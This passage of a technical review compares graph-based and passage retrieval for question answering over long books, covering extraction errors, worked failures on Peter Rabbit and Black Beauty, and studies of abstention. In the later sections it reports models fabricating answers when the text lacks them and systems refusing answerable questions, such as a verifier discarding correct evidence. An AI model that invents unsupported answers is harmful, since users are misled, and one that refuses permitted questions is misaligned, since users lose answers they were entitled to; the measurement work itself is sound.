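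Han and colleagues found the same bias towards one position. In one comparison of meeting summaries, GPT-4o judged GraphRAG's local search more comprehensive than passage retrieval 97% of the time with the answers in one order and 12% in the other. With the newer GPT-5.4 as judge, the figures were 44% and 12%. Averaged over both orders, GPT-5.4 preferred GraphRAG's global search to passage retrieval for diversity in 57% and 54% of cases on the two sets of summaries, but for comprehensiveness in only 3% and 8%. Most of these summaries were about particular people or events, though, so this was not a direct test of themes.

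Chen and colleagues' test of PAGE-RAG comes closer. It used 125 broad questions about a collection of 61 documents and corrected for position. PAGE-RAG beat passage retrieval on comprehensiveness 49 times and lost 35 times, with 41 ties, a lead that could be chance. Microsoft's GraphRAG beat PAGE-RAG by 65 to 39, with 21 ties, but it read about 136,500 tokens per question, compared with about 2,000 for PAGE-RAG. The graph may not have made the difference, since Edge and colleagues got answers about as broad from the source text without a graph.

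### What else a graph costs and offers

Most graph systems also cost far more to prepare than a passage index. Xiang and colleagues found that indexing one novel of about 56,000 tokens used 330,000 tokens with HippoRAG 2, 474,000 with LightRAG and 655,000 with Microsoft's GraphRAG, or 6 to 12 times the length of the book. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the HippoRAG 2 index would cost about $2.06. The same amount would pay for the input to about 160 questions with the whole novel cached in the prompt. A cheaper model could build the index for less, but the results with GPT-4o suggest that the index may be worse.

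Building the graph also takes longer as the collection grows. On MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed just over two minutes to build the index for passage retrieval, about an hour and a half for GraphRAG and over two hours for another graph system.

A graph can still be worth having when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it can make connections easier to check. In Fu's system, for example, a reader can go from a relation to the quotation behind it, or from a sentence to the relations that depend on it. A graph adds little for a single fact, because a reader can check the retrieved passage directly. It is more useful when a clue in the first chapter concerns someone who has a different name in the last. The graph can show why the system treats both names as the same person, and a reader can disagree. This applies only to graphs that keep their links to the text, and there seems to be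 no experiment on whether such links help readers catch more errors.

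## Where do graph-based pipelines fail?

A graph-based system has to record the evidence when it builds the graph, find it when someone asks a question, and read it correctly in the prompt. If each of these three steps worked for 90% of questions, independently of the others, the system would get about 73% right. Each step needs its own remedy, but the final score doesn't show which one failed. A better answering model can't use evidence that is missing from its prompt, and improving the graph won't help if the model misreads evidence it already has.

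### Clues that never reach the graph

Fu's thirty graphs of detective novels came from two programs. An older one, which used Qwen2.5 7B to extract entities and relations, built 20 of them, and a newer one with Qwen3.5 9B built the other ten. The test questions come with annotations that mark the paragraphs containing the clues and the answer, so Fu could check how many of these places each set of graphs covered:

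| Program | Clue positions covered | Answer positions covered | Correct, best graph route | Correct, question and options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (20 novels) | 16.3% | 23.2% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Newer (10 novels) | 73.2% | 88.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Fu calls the index "the first bottleneck" and argues that no search method can repair a graph that never contained the evidence, which is true if the search uses only the graph. But answers from the graphs that missed five sixths of the clues scored about as well as answers from the other graphs, and they improved more over the score obtained without the book.

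There are two likely reasons. The best graph route also searched by keyword and by embedding, so it may have found clues that the graph lacked. And the answering model was too weak to benefit much from better evidence. When Fu gave it every annotated clue paragraph, it was right 47 to 62% of the time, depending on which option was correct. (That is the version of the test that Fu trusts. In another, which listed the options first, the model scored 79% when the answer was D and 22 to 53% when it was A, B or C.)

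The coverage figures are also rough. A graph counted as covering a position if the evidence stored with one of its nodes shared at least eight consecutive characters with the annotated paragraph. The novels are in Chinese, where eight characters make a phrase of several words. This rule misses paraphrases, so if the older program tended to paraphrase the evidence it stored, its graphs contained more than 16% of the clues. The two programs also processed different novels. Still, the gap is large, and a developer can run the same kind of check on a few annotated chapters before asking any questions.

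Pruning a graph could lose more evidence. In both sets, about 54% of the nodes with annotated evidence were in the graph's 2-core, the part left after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than two links. Only 18% of the other nodes were in the core in one set and 33% in the other, so well-connected nodes are a good place to look for evidence. But a developer who kept only the core would lose the remaining 46% or so of the evidence nodes.

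### Relations that are nearly right

A graph can also contain a relation that differs slightly from the text. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, checked 64 relations by hand against the passages they cited. GPT-5 had extracted them from 25 articles. Half came from tests in which the graph successfully supported a statement about the article, and half from tests in which it failed to. Each relation has three parts (two entities and the link between them), which makes 96 parts per group:

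| Judgement | Successful tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 88 | 77 |
| Too general | 6 | 9 |
| Distorted | 2 | 6 |
| Invented | 0 | 4 |

Overgeneralizing was the most common error, more common than distortion and invention combined, and distortion was twice as common as invention. In *Peter Rabbit*, "Peter ate vegetables" would be too general, because the book lists lettuces, French beans and radishes. "Mr. McGregor put a sieve on Peter" would be a distortion, because he only intended to. "The camomile tea had honey in it" would be an invention. A reader might notice the honey, but the other two errors are easy to miss because they closely resemble what the book says.

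The link was wrong most often, with 13 errors in 64 relations, compared with 7 for each of the two entities. Between 13 and 27 of the relations (20 to 42%) therefore contained an error. This range overstates the error rate for the whole graph, because half the sample came from failed tests, which made up under a tenth of all tests. However, checking the graph's relations doesn't reveal facts that the model left out.

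One remedy for distortion is to store the conditions along with the relation. Abolhasani and colleagues attach notes about time, place and uncertainty, which could include a word like "intended". Removing these notes lowered the share of statements that the graph supported from 91.4% to 82.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Using a stronger model in the same pipeline helped even more, raising the share from 75.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91.4% with GPT-5.

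How much do bad triples harm the answers? Nishida and colleagues built GraphRAG-style graphs of 1,500 biomedical abstracts and about 4,000 Wikipedia articles. They used triples from human annotators, from small models trained on annotated examples, and from GPT-4o-mini with three examples in its prompt. In the next table, precision is the share of extracted relations that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' relations that the model found. The last column gives the share of correct answers that appeared in the replies:

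| Texts | Source of triples | Precision | Recall | Answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | annotators | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| | trained small models | 66.0% | 70.2% | 7.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 38.2% | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| Wikipedia | annotators | 100% | 100% | 18.3% |
| | trained small models | 66.5% | 58.9% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

On the biomedical texts, GPT-4o-mini found more of the true relations than the trained models, but its graph led to worse answers, presumably because false relations filled the summaries that the system searched. Some of the relations counted as false may be facts that the annotators overlooked. All the scores are low, partly because many questions have dozens of correct answers.

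With better settings for the later stages, the system found 56.7% of the biomedical answers using the annotators' triples and 28.0% using GPT-4o-mini's. The paper's text attributes the 56.7% to the trained models, but its table shows that the triples came from the annotators. Nobody has annotated triples for a new novel or contract, so a user should expect a result closer to the lower figure. Even with the annotators' triples, which the questions were based on, the system missed 43% of the answers, and those losses must have happened after extraction.

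### Three wrong answers about Peter Rabbit

Zhang and Marfurt publish one example of each kind of error they saw in GroundedKG-RAG, all from *Peter Rabbit*:

| Question | System's answer | Reference answer | Right sentence in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the young rabbits' father? | The text does not mention the father of the young rabbits. | Mrs. McGregor baked him into a pie. | apparently not |
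| What does Peter have for dinner after getting back home? | Bread and milk and blackberries. | Chamomile tea | yes |
| Where does Peter see his lost clothing? | In the tool-shed. | On McGregor's scarecrow | yes |

The book does mention the father near the beginning, when Mrs. Rabbit warns her children about Mr. McGregor's garden, where their father "had an accident" and ended up in a pie. But she calls him "your Father", so the software has to work out whom she is talking to before it can connect him with "the young rabbits' father". It evidently failed, since the closest nodes it found for this phrase were the rabbits' mother, the title of the book and Peter's cousin Benjamin.

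The verb "happened" did not help either, because it stands for whatever the book says took place, which here was an accident and a pie. The software looked for nodes similar to "happen" and found another "happen" and two instances of "come". Zhang and Marfurt print only the numbers of the eight sentences the search returned, so it isn't certain that the warning was missing, but the answer suggests it was. They attribute the error to the way the graph was built. AMR parsing, which would name the node "father", should make that node easier to match.

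In the supper error, the software reasonably matched "for dinner" with "for supper" and retrieved the sentence about Peter's sisters. It probably retrieved the sentence about the tea because that sentence mentions Peter. Zhang and Marfurt count this as a retrieval error, but the model had both sentences and chose the wrong one.

This wrong answer would pass most automatic checks because it is based on a real sentence in the prompt. To reject it, a checker must determine who ate the blackberries, which the graph's edges should show. It could follow the edges from the proposed answer back to the eaters and reject the answer if Peter wasn't one of them. GroundedKG-RAG does not do this, although it would be a natural use for edges that its search ignores.

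Zhang and Marfurt instead suggest filtering out distracting sentences and using a stronger model. Filtering by similarity seems risky because the distracting sentence resembles the question more than the correct sentence does. A stronger model is more likely to help, since gpt-5-nano is small.

In the clothing example, the software matched "clothing" with "his jacket", "the little jacket and the shoes" and the less useful "underneath". The search returned the sentence in which Mr. McGregor hangs up the jacket and shoes as a scarecrow, but the model again attached a real detail from the story to the wrong thing. It answered with the tool-shed, where Peter hides in a watering can after losing the clothes.

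The question itself is also flawed, because it assumes that Peter saw his clothes. A careful reader could say where they were, but nothing in Potter's text indicates that Peter ever sees the scarecrow, and he runs home without looking behind him. The annotators worked from a plot summary, which may have introduced the idea that he saw them.

### One character at different times

Graph-based pipelines can fail when facts about an entity change during a text. In *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*, Peter has a new blue jacket when he enters the garden and no jacket when he comes home. If the graph has one node for Peter, both facts belong to it. The model can still read them in order if the node keeps its source sentences and their positions. But GraphRAG and LightRAG also merge descriptions of an entity from different parts of a text, and a description such as "a young rabbit in a blue jacket" is no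 longer true when Peter comes home.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency*, give an example from the first *Harry Potter* novel. Hermione begins as a stickler for rules, but after Harry and Ron save her from a troll, she becomes their friend and helps them break some. Someone might ask how she would react, after the troll, to a friend's plan to break a rule. A merged node would probably describe the stickler and lead to the wrong answer. (The paper muddles the order of events itself. It has Hermione brew an illegal potion to protect the Stone, but she brews it in the second novel, for a different purpose.)

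The E2RAG system keeps mentions of a character from different chunks as separate nodes, each with a description that suits its part of the story. It also creates a node for each event, merging repeated mentions but recording every place where the event comes up. It links a character to an event if both come from the same chunk and the event's description contains the character's name. A language model adds edges between events, with labels such as "precedes", "causes" and "reveals".

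For each question, the system finds the most similar characters and events, then follows the edges one step from those events. This should help with questions like who jinxed Harry's broom, where the scene at the match points to Snape and the reader learns only near the end that it was Quirrell. The search could follow a "reveals" edge from the match to the later scene, but that edge exists only if the model, processing one chunk at a time, connected Quirrell's confession with a match six chapters earlier. The rule about names can also fail, because the software won't link an event to a character if the event's description says "Miss Granger" and the character's node says "Hermione".

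To test the system, Zhang and colleagues had language models write 1,028 questions about 18 stories, a set they call ChronoQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and six other models or versions scored them from 1 to 10. Some systems also used a drafted answer, which means that the model first guessed the answer without the book and the system used this guess in its search:

| System | Average score |
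|---|---|
| E2RAG with a drafted answer (best of four versions) | 6.40 |
| LightRAG, hybrid search | 6.25 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 6.23 |
| E2RAG | 6.13 |
| Passage retrieval with a drafted answer | 5.55 |
| Passage retrieval | 5.39 |
| LightRAG, hybrid search, with a drafted answer (best of four versions) | 5.37 |

E2RAG, which keeps mentions separate, beat the systems that merge them only when it also used drafted answers, and then by 0.15 points out of 10. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drafts work especially well with separate mentions, since the same drafts made LightRAG much worse. They may be right, but the drafts also let the model use what it learned in training. The stories include *Pride and Prejudice*, *Les Misérables* and two *Harry Potter* novels, so GPT-4o-mini can probably guess well about them, but its guesses about an unpublished report would be less useful.

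ChronoQA may also be a weak test of whether a system keeps track of time. About two thirds of its questions concern characters or cause and effect, and the rest cover subjects such as symbolism and setting. One question, on how Watson's narration conveys Holmes's eagerness to explain his reasoning over dinner, depends on a single scene. The average score could hide a benefit on questions that require knowing the order of events.

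Following more edges didn't help. The best version's score fell from 6.40 with one step to 6.30 with two, and stayed below 6.40 with four or eight. Building the graph for *The Phantom of the Opera* took 808,000 tokens, compared with 456,000 for LightRAG and 1.3 million for GraphRAG.

Keeping every mention separate avoids one kind of mistake, but a system still has to identify which mentions refer to the same character. Abolhasani and colleagues audited this step on three related technical standards. Of 249 decisions about entities, 11 merged things that were different and 16 altered an entity incorrectly. Among 120 of the resulting entities, 9 had duplicates that the software missed. Novels are harder than technical standards, which define their terms and use them consistently. In Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty*, the horse who tells the story is called Darkie, Black Beauty, Black Auster, Jack,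 Blackie and Old Crony at various times.

### Evidence at opposite ends of a book

Sumit and colleagues also used *Black Beauty* to develop LadderRAG, their graph-free system. It splits a book into passages of about 400 tokens, summarizes the chapters and groups of chapters, and writes five "cards" on the book's structure, characters, terms, chronology and recurring themes. It then searches all of these by keyword and embedding. Preparing a book costs about 41 cents.

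The CrossChapterQA test has 1,853 questions about 14 books. Each question depends on at least two separate parts of a book, and the first and last of these parts are typically half the book apart. For example, one question is which cough in *Black Beauty* is heard three times and what it comes to mean. The cough belongs to Ginger, a horse, who coughs in a burning stable, then after a hard season of hunting, and finally as a worn-out cab horse. The first version of LadderRAG retrieved six passages from other chapters, including two about the cough of Jerry, a cab driver, and answered that the cough was Jerry's.

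Sumit and colleagues examined a dozen wrong answers and traced eight to the search. In some, a passage had the right words but described the wrong event. In others, the system gave the first meeting instead of the last, or credited the narrator with a story that another character tells. A later review also found objects misread as symbols and characters lost when their names changed.

They redesigned the system four times, testing each version on the same 80 questions about *Black Beauty*. A model judge again flagged the answers that were clearly wrong:

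| Version | Main change | Recall | Flagged answers | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | first version | 0.34 | 35% | $0.0029 |
| v2 | splits the question and limits passages per chapter | 0.52 | 22% | $0.0033 |
| v3 | adds a verifier that can reject passages | 0.69 | 40% | $0.0161 |
| v4 | replaces the verifier with a checklist; drops cards and summaries | 0.72 | 30% | $0.0050 |
| v4b | restores the cards and summaries | 0.71 | 21% | $0.0053 |

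From v2 to v3, the search found more of the required chapters, but the share of flagged answers nearly doubled. The verifier was meant to catch the errors described above by testing each passage against conditions in the question, such as who was speaking or whether the event came early or late. But it often rejected correct evidence because the book used different words. For a question about the sorts of men that Black Beauty's mother describes, it rejected passages that didn't contain the phrase "third sort". Of the 31 flagged answers, 16 included the words "not found".

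The verifier's requirements were sensible, but it applied them to a passage's wording and could remove the passage altogether. In v4, the answering model received the requirements as a checklist along with the passages, so it could disregard differences in wording. But without the cards and summaries, v4 confused speakers and did badly on questions about why the book is arranged as it is. The difference between v2's 22% and v4's 30% is only seven answers, so part of it could be chance.

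The recall measure may also explain some of the mismatch. It counted a required chapter as found if the search returned any passage from that chapter, so returning the wrong scene from the right chapter could raise recall.

On the other 13 books, Sumit and colleagues ran the final version only on the 178 questions that the first version had got wrong. Recall rose from 0.36 to 0.79, and human annotators scored the answers 6.4 out of 10 on average. Some improvement was likely because these questions were selected for the first version's failures, and the final version might do worse on some questions that the first had answered well. Across all the scored answers, those with passages from every required chapter averaged 6.9, and the rest averaged 6.0.

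Some of the worst answers followed fairly successful searches. When asked for the order of four episodes that the narrator of *The Prisoner of Zenda* remembers, the system retrieved three of the four required chapters but answered that the passages didn't contain his list. When asked about an author whom Holmes quotes twice in *The Sign of the Four*, it found a different book that Holmes also quotes twice.

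### Which of these errors would a graph prevent?

Sumit and colleagues did not compare LadderRAG with a graph system, so the answers here are inferences from how graphs work:

| Error | Would a graph prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Jerry's cough instead of Ginger's | Yes, if the search uses the edge between the cough and the character. A search for the node "cough" alone would return both. |
| All the passages come from one chapter | Often, because a node lists its sentences from the whole book. |
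| A character changes names | Yes, if the software connected the names when it built the graph. If it didn't, the error affects every question about that character. |
| The wrong speaker | Sometimes. Ginger tells her life story as "I" to a narrator who is also "I", so the software has to tell the two apart. |
| The first meeting instead of the last | Only if the graph records the order of events or the position of each sentence. |
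| The book and the question use different words | No. Matching nodes has the same difficulty, as the question about the rabbits' father shows. |
| A check rejects correct evidence | No. A graph built with strict checks can lose correct relations in the same way. |
| A "why" question gets a plot summary | No. The model has the evidence but misunderstands what the question asks for. |

Simpler tools can do some of the same work. LadderRAG's limit on passages per chapter spreads the search across the book, and its characters card helps connect a description in the question with a name. LadderRAG was also meant to filter for early and late events, which might have helped with first and last meetings, but a bug kept the filter from running in the last two versions.

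## Will the model say so when the text does not answer?

Suppose again that someone asks what Peter's mother sweetened the camomile tea with. *Peter Rabbit* doesn't include this detail, and a model with the whole story in its prompt can in principle establish that by reading to the end. But if a model has only 36 retrieved sentences and none mentions a sweetener, it can't determine whether the book omits the detail or the search missed the passage, because the prompt is the same in both cases. When GroundedKG-RAG replied that the text did not mention the young rabbits' father, the retrieved sentences probably didn't mention him, but the book does.

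A search by embedding always returns its best matches, however poor, so it gives no warning when the answer is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast it with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page.

A retrieval system can accurately report only that it found no passage with the answer. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a graph-based system whose refusals are a little more informative. Before the model writes a refusal, software determines whether the topic is missing from the knowledge base or present without the needed information, and the model tells the user which. But a topic can also be missing because the software failed to extract it when building the graph.

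In practice, models don't seem to benefit much from having the full text. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models on long patient histories, including questions whose conclusions the history did not support. On those questions, the models averaged 14.8% correct with the full history, 33.5% with passages retrieved by embedding, and 30.9% with a hybrid method. The hybrid method also had the best score on answerable questions, 63.1%.

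This agrees with the results from *LaRA*, and as there, some of the correct refusals after retrieval are probably luck.

### Refusal as a separate step

Most systems simply tell the model to keep to the supplied text. PAGE-RAG adds an explicit decision. For a question q and retrieved evidence E, the system estimates whether the evidence is sufficient, and the estimate s determines the output:

Output = an answer with citations, if s(q, E) = 1

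Output = a refusal, if s(q, E) = 0

Chen and colleagues do not explain how the system makes this estimate. They tested it with 12 unanswerable questions for each of their two books, in addition to the answerable ones:

| System | Refused, *Simulacra* | Refused, *Solitude* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE-RAG | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 24 |
| LightRAG | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 21 of 24 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 20 of 24 |
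| Passage retrieval | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 24 |

These sets are very small. A system that made up answers to one in ten unanswerable questions would still have an 8% chance of refusing all 24. Chance could easily explain PAGE-RAG's lead of three over LightRAG, but not its lead of 16 over passage retrieval.

All three graph systems did far better than the one without a graph, but PAGE-RAG's refusals come from its refusal step. When Chen and colleagues switched off that step and kept the graph, PAGE-RAG refused only 4 of the 24 questions, fewer than passage retrieval did. The three versions that kept the step but lost some other part, such as the original passages, still refused all 24. A developer could presumably add the step to passage retrieval too, though Chen and colleagues did not try that.

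Without the step, measured accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 90.1% to 95.1%. The version that made things up would therefore have looked better on an ordinary test, which has only answerable questions.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues combine accuracy and correct refusals in a balanced score, which is their harmonic mean:

Balanced score = 2 × accuracy × refusals / (accuracy + refusals)

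With the step: 2 × 90.1 × 100 / (90.1 + 100) = 94.8

Without it: 2 × 95.1 × 16.7 / (95.1 + 16.7) = 28.4

The ordinary average of 95.1 and 16.7 would be 55.9. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a system can't make up for fabrication with a few more correct answers.

Removing the step gained 9 correct answers out of 182 and lost 20 correct refusals out of 24. (The paper also reports that 22 of the 24 unanswerable questions received substantive answers, which conflicts with the 4 remaining refusals. Perhaps two replies declined and then answered.) Even if a fabricated answer did no more harm than an unnecessary refusal, the step would be worth keeping if more than about 6% of the questions were unanswerable. For someone reading a contract, a fabricated clause does far more harm than a refusal, so the threshold is lower.

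However, the balanced score's accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between refusing an answerable question and answering it wrongly, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often each happened. PAGE-RAG failed on 18 of the 182 answerable questions, so it refused at most 10% of them. It matters a good deal to users whether those 18 replies were refusals or confident mistakes.

### What happens when the prompt forbids invention?

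A cheaper method is to add an instruction. In their experiment with Balzac's novels, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every test twice. The second prompt had one extra rule: if the text neither stated nor implied the information, the model was to answer that the text did not mention it. The rule ended with "Don't make it up." These are the results with the longest prompt each model could take, without the rule and with it:

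| Model | Facts found | Correct inferences | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 14% → 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 16% → 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 22% → 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 27% → 10% |

The rule made much difference only for GPT-5 mini. Its fabrication rate fell by 17 points, but the share of the text's facts that it found also fell by 17 points. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". Gemini's results barely changed.

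The trade-off was much better at shorter lengths. Averaged over all lengths, the rule lowered GPT-5 mini's fabrication rate from 26% to 10%, while its scores fell by only 6 points on facts and 4 on inferences. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 13% to 9% with almost no drop in its scores. A developer who tests the rule on short documents may therefore overestimate how well it will work on long ones.

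Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measure fabrication with a faithfulness score, the share of unanswerable questions for which the model made nothing up. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 73% to 90%. But a model that answered "not mentioned" to every question would score 100%.

In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's experiment with scattered facts, GPT-5 mini with the extra rule scored 100% for faithfulness but 0% for both facts and inferences in three of the nine patterns, evidently because it refused all 30 questions. Without the rule, it had found 60% of the facts in two of those patterns. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that with a milder instruction the model might refuse less and fabricate more, but they didn't test one.

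### Do models recognize insufficient evidence?

To refuse at the right times, a model has to recognize when its evidence is insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true or known in advance, so software can apply the definition while a system is running. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

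Given one example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly in 93% of 115 human-labelled cases. But when the text was insufficient, models asked to answer questions rather than judge the evidence frequently gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval made models refuse less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without any text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. They find this paradoxical, but these percentages seem to cover all the questions, including those whose answers were in the retrieved text, so some of the drop is the intended effect of retrieval.

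Joren and colleagues advise against having a system refuse whenever the text is insufficient, because the models they tested still gave correct answers in 35 to 62% of such cases. Some were lucky guesses at yes/no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. This is a good reason not to refuse general questions, but a weak one when the question is about a particular document, since the answer should come from that document.

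One proposed compromise uses a simple statistical model to combine the sufficiency label with the answering model's own confidence, and the system refuses to answer when the combined score falls below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10%. A hospital could set a higher threshold than a games website and accept more refusals.

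These models are now old, but work from 2026 finds the same weakness, at least in small models. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They then gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
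| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would choose SmolLM2, the smallest of the 12, which almost never refuses anything.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got a far more encouraging result from models of similar size. When the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 3% of the time if the prompt told them to abstain. Most of the difference probably comes from how each study made its questions unanswerable. Setiawan replaced every passage that contained the answer with a related one. Chen, Hua and Xiao often left part of the evidence in place, or paired a passage with a question written to look as if the passage answered it. On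 a well-known set of questions about Wikipedia, they found that counting the question's words in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99% of the time, but from unanswerable questions written about the same passage only 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues give no examples of PAGE-RAG's 24 unanswerable questions, so it is hard to know how difficult they were.

Setiawan also found that, when all the evidence was there, the instruction reduced the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that turned into refusals, 54% had been wrong and 46% right, so whether the models withheld an answer depended little on whether it was correct.

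The study's main finding is that the same models answered 41.6% of questions when one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. Setiawan counts each of these answers as a failure to abstain, but 63% of them repeated what the altered passage stated, which would be a faithful answer to a question about a single document.

Another approach checks the evidence before the answering model runs. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a program that combines three signals into a score: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages sufficient as a whole. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, the program ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model asked directly. The check takes about 37 milliseconds. A real system has no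 second version to compare with, so someone has to choose the score below which passages count as insufficient. When the score is low, the system can refuse to answer, search again, or send the model the whole book.

### Searching again can make it worse

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a drawback of searching again, using 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The systems tested searched a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, which had answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features added to the wiki later, so the right response was to admit to not knowing. One of these was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The copy describes leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, but not copper.

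They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 40 configurations. The averages were as follows:

| Text supplied | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable) | Accuracy (answerable) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model wanted them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped with both kinds of question, but letting the model search further lowered the rate of correct refusals by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. When asked about the "Sulfur Cube", for example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer after one search. Further searches found a page on the Magma Cube, and the model then answered that the two were the same creature.

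The cause may be the amount of text retrieved rather than repeated searching. In a test with 11 of the models, fetching ten passages instead of five in one search also lowered the rate, from 56.8% to 51.7%. A model with more related text seems more likely to find something that passes for an answer. If that continues up to the length of a novel, it would help explain why the full text did worst on unanswerable questions about patients.

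In about 14% of cases after one search, the model denied the premise instead of fabricating an answer, for example by replying that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error because the model can't know what the game has since added. A novel's text doesn't change, so denying the premise may well be justified if the model has read the whole book, but not if it has read only five passages.

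They also gave the model a single passage and told it to answer only from that text. The configurations in this test refused 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. The search had found the right passage for only 46% of the answerable questions, so many of these refusals correctly followed the instruction even though the wiki contained the answer. LadderRAG's verifier similarly caused refusals of answerable questions when it rejected correct evidence.

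Newer and larger models were not reliably better at admitting ignorance, although larger ones answered more accurately. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about size and argues for dedicated training. Thakur and colleagues tested its 3-billion-parameter model. Without that training, the model admitted not knowing 36% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 76% with Abstain-R1's own prompt. The trained version reached 88% with Abstain-R1's prompt, so most of the gain came from the prompt. With that prompt, training added 12 points and lowered the share of answerable questions attempted by 3 points, which is a good tradeoff, but both versions still refused about a quarter of the answerable questions.

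None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

### The two rates a fair comparison needs

A comparison between retrieval and full-context prompting should report two error rates besides accuracy:

Fabrication rate = unanswerable questions given a specific answer / all unanswerable questions

False refusal rate = answerable questions refused / all answerable questions

A question should count as unanswerable only if the book does not contain the answer. Otherwise, a retrieval system gets credit for refusing a question when its search missed the answer.

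Combining the two rates into one number doesn't work well, because the right balance depends on what people ask. Here are both kinds of error for four of the systems that Thakur and colleagues tested with one search. (The first column includes denied premises, so it is higher than the fabrication rate.)

| Model | Unanswerable, did not admit it | Answerable, refused | Errors per 100 questions if 10% are unanswerable | If 50% are unanswerable |
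|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.7% | 4.3% | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.3% | 21.3% | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 84.4% | 0.1% | 9 | 42 |
| Trust-Align 3B, trained to abstain | 10.7% | 56.4% | 52 | 34 |

Qwen makes fewer than half as many of these errors as Gemini when one question in ten is unanswerable, but more than twice as many when half of them are. Gemma makes the fewest in both cases, so a model can have a low rate of one kind of error without a high rate of the other.

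The test would also need more than 400 unanswerable questions per system to distinguish reliably between fabrication rates of 5% and 10%. The questions should be close to the book's contents, like the one about what sweetened the tea.

Zhang and Marfurt do not report either rate for GroundedKG-RAG or the full text. Their scoring counts the system's refusal to answer the question about the rabbits' father as a wrong answer.
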